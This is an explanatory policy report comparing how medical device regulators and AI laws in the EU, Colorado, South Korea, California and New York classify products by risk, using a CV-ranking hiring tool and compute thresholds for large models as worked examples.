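In 1992 regulators and trade associations from Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia formed the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF). The GHTF could not compel its members, so it published guidance. *Principles of Medical Devices Classification* (2012) is the last version of its model classification rules. The rules sort devices into four classes, with bandages in class A, hypodermic needles in B, lung ventilators in C and heart valves in D. The class depends on the device's intended use and on features such as whether it enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it keeps the patient alive. A device that falls under two rules goes in the higher class.

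GHTF hoped that if every country adopted the same device classes, and the same checks for each class, regulators everywhere might one day accept a single approval. But it let a regulator use a different class for a type of device if the regulator's past experience with that type pointed to one.

The Task Force also admitted that "risk-based" is a misnomer for such schemes, because the rules classify devices by how badly they could hurt someone, without accounting for how likely that is. It expected regulators to account for likelihood by requiring more or less evidence. Two countries could therefore put a device in the same class and still require different trials, as Europe and the United States did with coronary stents.

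Among the big markets, the EU's rules are closest to the Task Force's model. According to the European *Guidance on classification of medical devices*, the MDR's rules largely correspond to the Task Force's. Europe may have influenced the Task Force at first, since it already had four classes in the 1990s. Southeast Asian governments went further and put classes A to D into a treaty, which took effect in 2015. Malaysia signed it only in 2020 but had already written the four classes into its 2012 regulations, according to Malaysia's Medical Device Authority's *Harmonised Classification of Medical Devices in ASEAN*.

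The United States helped write the shared classification model but kept its own system. *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI* (Han and Ceross, 2026) describes how the US, EU and Chinese systems differ. The EU applies 22 written rules to a device's characteristics. The FDA has more than 1,700 product codes, and a new device's class depends largely on whether an equivalent device is already on sale. China classifies devices by looking them up in a catalogue.

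### Four categories for software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, took over from the Task Force in 2011. Its main attempt to classify software, *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), covers programs that serve a medical purpose on their own, not the code that runs a device such as a pacemaker.

A program's category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the decision relies on the program's output. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

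| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving care if it guides the next test or treatment, as a triage program does, and as informing care if its output will not trigger any near-term action. A condition is critical when accurate or quick action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. In a serious condition, accuracy still matters a great deal, for instance to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but there is usually time to catch a mistake. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment.

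The back-pain program, for example, drives care, because it recommends either conservative treatment or a surgeon. The seriousness of the condition is harder to judge. Long-standing back pain changes slowly and patients can often manage it, which suggests a non-serious condition and category I. But a wrong referral could lead to an unnecessary operation, and IMDRF counts the avoidance of unnecessary interventions as a mark of a serious condition, which gives category II. One could even argue for category III, because IMDRF associates major treatment with critical conditions. Category II seems the best answer, since the patient is not in danger and the doctor has time to disagree, but a maker could still reasonably argue for category I.

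The program would rise to category III if patients used it without a professional, because IMDRF would then classify the serious condition as critical. A version that diagnosed the cause of the pain from a scan would also be in category III.

The maker's description still matters. In IMDRF's examples, software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, while software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the doctor's other information, is in category III. Some results are odd, such as category III including both an app that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus and a program that plans radiation treatment for tumours.

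IMDRF wrote that its framework was not a regulatory classification and did not imply that countries' rules would converge. The forum compared its categories to those for laser protection, which also rank products without determining how regulators should control them.

In the *IMDRF Document Implementation Report* (IMDRF, 2025), eight members, including the EU and the United States, report that they follow all the relevant elements of the 2014 framework. Yet of the two, only the EU requires an outside review of the back-pain program. Both can truthfully say they follow the framework because it does not require them to put any product in a particular class.

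In January 2025, the forum published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025), which supplements the 2014 table but does not replace it. The document extends to software inside machines and adds a long list of features for makers to describe, including how independently the software acts, whether users can follow its reasoning, and whether it keeps learning after sale. It suggests that makers estimate risk by assuming the software will fail and then asking how much harm would follow. The final version also reminds makers to reassess the risk when the software changes (RAPS, 2025). In September, IMDRF (2025) published a draft on change plans, which let a maker and a regulator agree on future updates in advance.

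The most useful addition against classification shopping may be a template for stating a program's intended purpose, with blanks for the condition, patients, users and setting. A maker that fills in every blank has less room to be vague. But the template is optional, and IMDRF declined to prescribe a single "correct" category for any device. Six members, again including the EU and the United States, reported full implementation by September 2025, seven months after publication, though the forum's guidance allows a year or more.

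### Do regulators mean the same thing by risk?

Han and Ceross tried to measure how much the Chinese, US and EU class systems have in common. They collected 141,942 device records: 65,703 from China, 53,745 from the United States and 22,494 from the EU's database, Eudamed. From the EU's rules they derived seven features, such as whether a device is an implant, whether it enters the body through surgery and whether it stays there for more than 30 days. They trained a program to predict each device's class from its written description, then retrained it with the seven features added. If the European concepts also determined classes in China and the United States, the added features should have improved the predictions there.

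The features barely improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1, penalising both missed devices and false matches. With features extracted from the text in the same way everywhere, the score rose by 0.004 for China and 0.003 for the United States. Methods adapted to each country's records raised the gain for China to 0.024, but the researchers attribute at least 80% of that gain to the extraction method. Features built from the American product codes added nothing useful elsewhere.

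Han and Ceross also trained a program only on American and Chinese records and had it classify European devices. It put 97.9% of the EU's class I devices in class II. They favor the explanation that class I means something different in Europe, where it includes every device that no other rule covers. In the United States and China, a device is in class I because a specific code or catalogue entry puts it there.

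The data allow a less pessimistic reading. Device descriptions already contain much of the relevant information. The word "stent", for example, indicates an implant, so a separate note saying so adds little. A small gain from adding such notes therefore does not prove that regulators think differently. The American records also came only from 510(k) clearances and premarket approvals, and most American class I devices need neither. The data included only 1,373 class I devices, probably an unusual selection, which gave the program little basis for learning what an ordinary one looks like. The European descriptions averaged only 36 characters, and in about half the cases, people who checked a sample by hand could not tell whether a feature applied.

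Without class I, the score for the European devices rose from 0.384 to 0.745. In all three systems, implants were especially likely to be in the top class. So regulators seem to agree roughly on what is most dangerous and to differ more about the bottom of the scale, where makers of diagnostic software have the most to gain from a lower class. Han and Ceross note that they tested one set of features and did not prove the systems incompatible. A better test would compare the classes of the same products in all three registers.

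### One audit for several regulators

Regulators found it easier to share factory visits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a recognised auditing organisation audits a manufacturer once against the requirements of every participating regulator. After a pilot from 2014 to 2016, the five full members, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, put the programme into practice in 2017. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the EU, Britain, Singapore and a World Health Organization programme as observers. Affiliates such as South Korea, Mexico and Israel also use the audit reports, but under their own rules and without a vote (Bouchra, 2026). Malaysia became an affiliate in September 2025, according to its Medical Device Authority's *Recognition of the MDA as an Affiliate Member of the MDSAP*.

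The audit covers the maker's quality system, which includes how it designs products, controls production and handles complaints. Countries have similar requirements for factories, and an auditor can check one country's extra requirements during the same visit. Risk classes apply to individual products, and each country sets them under its own law. After passing the audit, a maker still has to file with the FDA under the American class and apply for a Canadian licence under the Canadian one.

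Members also differ in how far they commit to the programme. The FDA may accept an audit report in place of a routine inspection, except for radiation controls, but it does not require makers to take part. Canada has required makers of class II, III and IV devices to hold the programme's certificates since January 2019, even if they sell only in Canada, according to Health Canada's *Notice*.

Participation in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) grew from 2,629 sites in September 2018 to 7,357 in June 2025. *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) gives the later figure and reports that Brazil may make the audit compulsory for foreign makers. The growth suggests that the audits save work, although some firms joined only to keep selling in Canada. A count of the inspections that regulators no longer carry out would be better evidence.

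Canada's requirement also reportedly led some smaller companies to delay entering the country and others to plan to leave (Mulero, 2019, *Canada Completes Transition to MDSAP*). Health Canada had expected some companies to give up their licences, and it cancelled most of the licences of firms that decided against the audit. The industry association said that most companies had made the change. An audit designed for five countries has few advantages for a small firm that sells only in Canada, and a firm with one small regulatory team might reasonably enter other markets first.

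The largest gap in the single-audit program's membership is the EU, which is only an observer. A company that sells on both sides of the Atlantic still needs audits under European law as well as an American inspection or a single audit. That may be starting to change, as MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) asks companies to let European regulators watch audits that combine the two sets of requirements. It also reports that Britain and South Korea are interested in full membership.

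### Accepting another country's certificates

Under mutual recognition, two governments agree to accept each other's assessments. The United States and the EU signed such an agreement in May 1998, covering medical devices, medicines, telecoms equipment and other goods. According to FDA guidance, each side would assess products against the importing country's requirements, so neither had to accept the other's rules. A German certifier could have examined a device for the American market, but only under American law and the American risk classification.

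Even this modest plan stalled. Under the rule that the FDA (1998) issued to carry it out, the agency would "normally endorse" reports from European bodies it had judged equivalent to its own reviewers, and only for certain products. Both sides had three years to build confidence in each other's assessors, after which each would list the ones it trusted. *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile*, an article in the trade publication Clinica, reported that the two sides had not finished the list. An FDA web page archived in 2004, *Third Party Inspections*, still said that the device part of the agreement would become operational later.

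Given what some European certifiers told the reporters with the fake hip in 2012, the FDA's caution looks sensible.

Switzerland's agreement with the EU worked until it lapsed for reasons unrelated to safety. It allowed Swiss certifiers to approve devices for the whole EU market. The device chapter was due for an update when the MDR began to apply in May 2021, and Switzerland had rewritten its law to match. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*, the European Commission refused to update the chapter because of a wider deadlock over Switzerland's institutional relations with the EU.

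On May 26, 2021, the European Commission (2021) announced that the EU would treat Swiss device makers like those of any other outside country. They now needed a representative in the EU, and a certifier there (a "notified body") for new medium- and high-risk devices. The EU also stopped accepting certificates that Swiss bodies had already issued, although the devices and the safety rules were the same as the day before. This hurt the one remaining Swiss notified body. Mondaq's *Trends and Developments* describes how makers that had relied on it could no longer sell the products it had certified in the EU.

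Switzerland kept accepting devices certified in the EU, although the EU did not reciprocate. Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* explains that this was meant to ease supply problems, but foreign makers had to appoint a Swiss representative. That requirement could be enough reason for the maker of a rarely used device to skip a small country. At its 2021 conference, the industry association Swiss Medtech said that exporters were coping after two years of preparation, but that the import situation was alarming (reported in Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's *Patient care in Switzerland*). The association was campaigning on the issue, and its warning did not include a count of missing products.

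### Relying on a stricter or a looser neighbour

Switzerland now practises reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment in its own decision and the arrangement need not be mutual. Australia accepts certificates from European notified bodies, and approvals by the American, Canadian and Japanese regulators, as evidence for its own decisions. The manufacturer must still classify the device under Australian rules, and the Australian regulator can examine the application itself. Great Britain has continued to accept CE-marked devices since Brexit, and in 2024 its regulator set out plans for a route to market for devices already approved in Australia, Canada or the United States. Gilbert (2023) warned in *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* that badly designed British deregulation could increase manufacturers' work by moving Britain away from its neighbours' rules.

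Reliance, where one regulator accepts another's approval, can help patients in small countries more than a shared risk class. The hypothetical firm with two markets skipped the smaller one, B, when both reviews took two years. If B accepted A's approval instead, the firm would sell in both markets from the third year. It would earn 81 million instead of 45 million, and people in B would get the product.

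Reliance is riskier when the stricter market accepts the quicker one's reviews. Suppose A, with its two-year review, accepted B's half-year review. The firm would start in B and sell in both markets for four and a half years, earning 141 million after the fee. Every firm would then have a reason to go to B first, and B's mistakes would reach A's patients. The CE mark has a similar effect. Each country that accepts it makes a certificate from the most lenient notified body more valuable, so reliance saves repeated work but can make certifier shopping more profitable.

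### Launch order

Canada's 2019 requirement and Switzerland's loss of recognition in 2021 each changed the rules in one country but not in its neighbours. Researchers could compare which devices arrived late, or never, in those countries and in similar ones, but nobody seems to have done so. The reports of small firms avoiding Canada are the closest thing to evidence that any of these arrangements changed where companies launched.

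A large effect on high-risk implants would be surprising, because most of the long American delay came before companies applied to the FDA, often during trials that a shared factory audit does not shorten. The EU and the United States both report having fully implemented IMDRF's guidance on clinical evidence, which sets common definitions and principles but lets each regulator decide how many patients a new heart device must be tested on.

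## One hiring tool under the AI laws of the EU, Colorado and South Korea

Device regulators have spent thirty years trying to align their risk classes. AI laws are much newer, and legislatures have mostly written their categories separately. Suppose a company sells employers a program that compares each CV with the job description, scores every applicant and puts the five highest scorers at the top of a list. A recruiter sees the list and can ignore it. Employers in Germany, Colorado and South Korea all want to buy the program.

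### The European Union

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including policing, education and employment. The employment uses include recruiting and selecting people, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The ranking program filters applications and evaluates candidates, so it starts out as high-risk.

The company might still escape the tier through Article 6(3). This lets a provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, exempt a listed system whose purpose is to do one of four things:

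- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate files;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

Guidance on these conditions is still in draft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes an example of nearly the same product, a matching tool that gives recruiters scores and a "top 5" list and lets them override it. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. It also thinks that scoring or ranking is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task, and that a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more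 than prepare for a decision.

Even a program that met one of the four conditions would lose the exemption if it profiled people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU privacy law: automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. A score for how well someone would do a job fits that definition. Another of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. That could be one of the permitted tasks, but the tool stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters.

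A company that wants the lighter tier therefore has to sell a program that does less. The Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews or sorts the contents of CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It classifies as high-risk a very similar sourcing tool, which takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for five years' experience also gets a list of matching people. Presumably the exempt software only stores and retrieves information, while the sourcing tool assesses candidates' fit, but modern search software does some of both. The Commission has not yet explained how to distinguish a list of search results from a shortlist.

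The same matching engine falls outside the listed use if only the job-seeker sees the results. The Commission's example is a service that ranks vacancies for a candidate. The computation could be identical to the recruiter's version, but employers cannot use it to reject applicants. Because this difference is substantive, a company that sells only the candidate's version is not engaging in arbitrage.

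Nobody outside the company has to approve its classification before sale. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A provider that accepts the high-risk tier also checks its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can require a notified body. Certifier shopping, a problem with medical devices, therefore cannot arise with hiring software. National authorities can later review the classification, order the company to meet the high-risk rules, and fine it if it chose the lower tier to avoid them.

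In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for systems that providers themselves declare exempt. Parliament and the member states kept a simplified version of the duty after the EU's data protection authorities objected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Without registration, outsiders would have had no way to count the exemptions.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a law postponing them came into force on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The duties will now apply to hiring tools from December 2, 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

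As with AI in medical devices, a program already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union's amending law clarifies that one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later sales of the same type and model. A ranking program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. But keeping the design unchanged might be difficult if the program runs on a language model that its supplier replaces every few months.

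### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It too had a "high-risk" category, for systems used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, which would have covered the ranking program. The developer and the employer would both have had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The employer would also have needed a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments.

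None of this took effect. On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the law was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the high-risk category and instead covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, education, lending and health care. A tool's output does so if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law therefore covers the ranking program, but it excludes clerical uses and administrative tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

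Its duties are much lighter than the old ones. The developer has to give employers documentation on the program's intended and harmful uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data that trained it. The employer has to tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and can do so with a prominent link. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the program's part in it. The applicant can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the result and may not simply defer to the program.

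*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, an American privacy group critical of the change, lists the requirements the legislature removed, including the duty of care, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Job applicants in Colorado will learn more about a rejection than they do now. But the new law does not require anyone to check beforehand whether the hiring program discriminates, although state discrimination law still applies to the result.

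Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the penalty at up to $20,000 per violation. If the state counted each unexplained rejection as a separate violation, an employer with 500 of them could owe up to $10 million. Until 2030, though, companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

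The start date of January 1, 2027 is uncertain. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law on free-speech and equal-protection grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge barred the state from penalising companies for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

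When the replacement law passed, xAI had signalled that it would file that request but had not yet done so. Davis Wright Tremaine put the filing deadline at June 11, 2026, but McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) ties it to the final adoption of the state's implementing rules, which the attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to write. If McDermott is right, Colorado might be unable to penalise anyone until well into 2027. EPIC suggested that the new law might make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it drops many of the provisions at issue.

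### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026, but the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's new law have not yet taken effect. The Korean act's strict category, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. One listed area is judgments with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations, with hiring and loan screening given as examples.

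The company must itself check whether the program is high-impact before selling it. If it is unsure, it can ask the science ministry to confirm. The EU's Act has no such procedure for hiring tools, so a careful company can get more certainty in Korea.

A provider of high-impact AI must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records. It must also tell users in advance that the product uses high-impact AI. But the user of a hiring program is normally the employer that buys it. Applicants are "affected persons" under the Act, so they may never receive the notice.

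The Act requires human review, but its text does not exempt systems that have it. However, a system falls in the tier only if its effect on people is significant, and a company could argue that a list a recruiter is free to ignore does not meet that test. Press coverage when the law took effect suggested that officials were open to this view. They reportedly saw driverless cars as almost the only product on the market that belonged in the tier, largely because a person still makes the final decision in most other listed areas. If that remains the ministry's position, the ranking program could fall outside the tier even though the Act lists hiring.

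A company can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, if it fails to notify users or ignores an order to correct a problem. Poor risk management does not lead directly to a fine. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

| | EU | Colorado, SB 26-189 | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier of the ranking program | High-risk | No tiers, but the law covers it | High-impact by the list, doubtful if a recruiter decides |
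| Main duties | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, registration | Documentation, notice, explanation and human reconsideration after a rejection | Risk management, explanation, human supervision, notice to users |
| Who decides the tier | Provider, subject to later review by authorities | Developer and employer, subject to action by the attorney general | Provider, which can ask the ministry to confirm |
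| Start date | December 2, 2027 | January 1, 2027, subject to xAI's lawsuit | January 22, 2026, with fines to follow later |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $20,000 per violation | 30 million won |

### Where a provider could gain

Under all three laws, the company makes the first judgment about its own product's risk and has a financial reason to choose the lower classification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%.

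The maximum fine for ignoring the high-risk duties is the higher of the two amounts in the table for large companies and the lower for small ones. A small company with €5 million in sales could therefore owe at most €150,000, well under the top estimate of compliance costs, so the fine alone might not persuade it to classify its tool as high-risk. The authorities' power to order changes could matter more. Customers could also matter more, because the Commission encourages them to check the register for systems that claim the exemption.

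The EU tier depends on the use the provider intends, so a company selling a general-purpose assistant might hope to avoid the high-risk tier by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service. Paul, Weiss warns that this would not work under the draft guidelines if the company's documentation, programming examples or marketing made hiring a foreseeable use. All the materials would have to exclude it consistently. The Commission would also assess linked components as one system if together they influence a decision, which addresses Paz's prediction that developers would split up high-risk systems.

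Colorado also considers how a developer designs, markets and documents its product, but it gives more protection to a developer that keeps its stated purpose narrow. If the company sells its program only for organising CVs and an employer uses it to rank people, the employer falls under Colorado's law. The developer is generally not liable for discrimination that results from a use outside its documentation. In the EU, an employer that adapts a general-purpose model for ranking could itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

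The three laws differ most on human review. Suppose 200 people apply for a job. One employer reads only the 20 applications the program ranks highest. Another reads all 200 and chooses whom to interview before looking at the ranking. Under the EU guidelines, the program's risk tier is the same in both cases, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. In Colorado, the first employer clearly falls under the law, while the second could argue that the ranking did not affect the outcome. In Korea, both might fall outside the rules if a recruiter's final say is enough.

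Colorado's test follows what happens to applicants more closely, since the program decided nothing in the second case. The EU's test is easier to check, because a regulator can read a product's documentation but would struggle to find out whether a recruiter read 200 applications or skimmed the top of the list and approved the rest. If the Korean ministry accepts any human sign-off, a company could leave the tier by adding a button for human approval.

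### How firms classify themselves

No one has yet directly counted how companies classify hiring software under these laws. Yew and colleagues catalogue ways firms could avoid the EU Act while complying with its letter, but in 2025 they found little documentation of firms doing so. The EU register should eventually help, because providers that exempt a system must give their reasons, but it will probably hold few entries before the duties start in December 2027.

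The closest evidence of how such laws work in practice comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. The rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

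The other employers may not use such tools, may have decided that the rule did not apply to them, or may have ignored it. An outsider cannot tell which, so the study does not prove that anyone misclassified a tool. It does suggest that a rule may have little visible effect when employers decide whether it applies to them, even if no company leaves the city. The EU's approach is better in this respect because a provider that claims the exemption must say so publicly.

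### Threats to leave

AI companies and their allies often warn that strict rules will drive the industry elsewhere, but not all of these warnings are about companies relocating. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the White House's science office that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". The company meant that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones, not that American developers would move. It counted 781 state AI bills proposed that year and asked for relief from state rules on the security of the most capable models, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

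OpenAI's argument has some force for models that anyone can download from abroad, but it is weak for the hiring program. A Chinese vendor doing business in Colorado would fall under the same law as an American one. So would the employer that bought its program, and the attorney general could easily enforce the law against that employer.

Anthropic did warn in its own submission that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but its concern was energy supply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that warning and also cites a well-known threat to leave over regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

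xAI has reacted to state laws by suing. In March 2026 it failed to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. In September a court again refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification". According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed and sued just days before it was due to take effect. The judge took the delay as a strong sign that the company did not fear irreparable harm.

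A lawsuit lets a company keep its customers while it fights the rule, so suing will usually be a better first step than leaving the market. Some firms could still leave later. The EU's high-risk duties have not started and Colorado repealed its own, so no company has yet had to choose between meeting them and leaving. A small vendor might well skip Colorado, as some small device makers reportedly stayed out of Canada when it made the shared factory audit compulsory.

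Abiri, a law professor, argues that such warnings serve mainly to weaken rules at home. They rest on what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a technological race. Abiri thinks this belief persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories.

OpenAI argued that American developers needed relief from state laws because America's lead over China was not wide and was narrowing. Abiri cites a performance gap that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but concludes that an advantage that disappears so fast is not worth the loss of safety rules. Abiri also quotes companies, senators and officials who use the race as an argument against regulation, though the quotations don't show that this argument caused any particular law to change. Colorado and the EU both pulled back on AI regulation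 in 2026, so they are good places to look for such an effect.

### Did regulators compete downward?

Governments compete downward when each weakens its rules to attract or keep companies. Colorado's retreat from its 2024 AI law partly fits this pattern, since critics said the law would stifle innovation and the industry lobbied hard against it. But an AI company could not have escaped the law by moving its office to Texas, because the duties applied to companies doing business in Colorado wherever they were based.

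Other explanations fit the timing better than downward competition between states. Polis had reservations about the law when he signed it and soon set up a group to revise it. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, the White House ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and the xAI case was the department's first such challenge. The article attributes the law's replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

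Polis also backed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban would have removed every state's rules at once, including Colorado's, so his support suggests a general dislike of state AI laws more than a plan to lure companies from neighbouring states. He may also have worried about Colorado being the only strict state, and his public position does not make his motive clear. Colorado's attorney general was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed the ban.

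The amending law attributes the EU's delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes the standards as a major problem that helped drive the extension. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification, publishing only a draft in May. Without the extension, companies would have had to meet requirements before they had detailed guidance on how to do so.

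The EU had already postponed its medical device deadlines when certifiers and manufacturers were not ready. The law amending the AI Act kept most of the high-risk requirements and added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. A government trying to undercut its rivals would have had little reason to add that ban or to reject the Commission's plan to end registration.

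Competition may still have made a delay easier to accept. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to loosen their AI rules, and cites a 2025 Commission plan that stresses competitiveness and aims to make Europe a world leader in AI. Late standards made August 2026 impractical, but they do not fully explain why lawmakers chose a sixteen-month delay or why they also softened the duty to train staff in using AI.

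China is a more plausible case of a country loosening its rules to compete. In 2023 its government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept strict controls on content. Abiri presents this as part of the same race, but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private.

A second European postponement would be easier to interpret than the first. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to whether standards were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If the standards are ready in late 2027 and the EU still moves the date, late standards will no longer explain the delay.

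## Computing-power thresholds for the most capable models

A language model that powers a hiring tool has too many possible uses for lawmakers to assign it a risk tier by intended purpose, so they classify such models by a property of the model itself. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train the model.

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would perform 10^19 operations a second in total and reach the threshold in about twelve days.

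A developer knows how much computing power it will use when it plans a training run, months before anyone can test what the model can do. Compute also rises roughly with ability and cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that threshold as the reference point for most American state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. President Trump revoked the order, but state laws kept the threshold.

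### One model under four laws

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | At least 10^26, plus two other tests |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Start date | August 2, 2025, enforceable from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 22, 2026, with fines to follow later |
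| Model with 5 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Korea's two other tests are whether the system uses the most advanced technology and whether it could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or rights. New York's law starts in January 2027, a date CSIS wrongly gives for California's.

The 10,000 chips would take about two months to train the model in the last row. Training it would use five times the EU's threshold for computing power and half the threshold everywhere else. Its developer would therefore have the full set of European duties but none under the other three laws' rules for the most capable models, even with billions of dollars in revenue.

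California also counts training after the first run, so the model can cross the state's threshold later. If the developer uses another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

In California, all developers above the computing-power threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A new laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales could therefore train one of the world's largest models without having to publish a framework.

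According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had estimates in May 2026 for three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that the Californian and New York laws would in practice cover only those three. That count is probably too low, because developers rarely publish their compute and nobody can estimate it reliably for many newer models. The ratio is more useful than the totals, and on these figures the EU's 10^25 threshold covers about six times as many models as the 10^26 threshold in the two state laws.

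### What the EU requires

The provider of every general-purpose model sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. These basic duties start at around 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's guidelines.

Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. It then has to:

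- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The developer of the 5 × 10^25 model has all of these duties in Europe. California separately requires one of them, a training-data summary, for models of any size, under the law that xAI failed to block.

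Legal requirements are more alike for models above every threshold. CSIS finds that nearly all the laws require a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. The EU still covers more kinds of harm. The American laws focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, a single death can be a reportable incident, and providers must also consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

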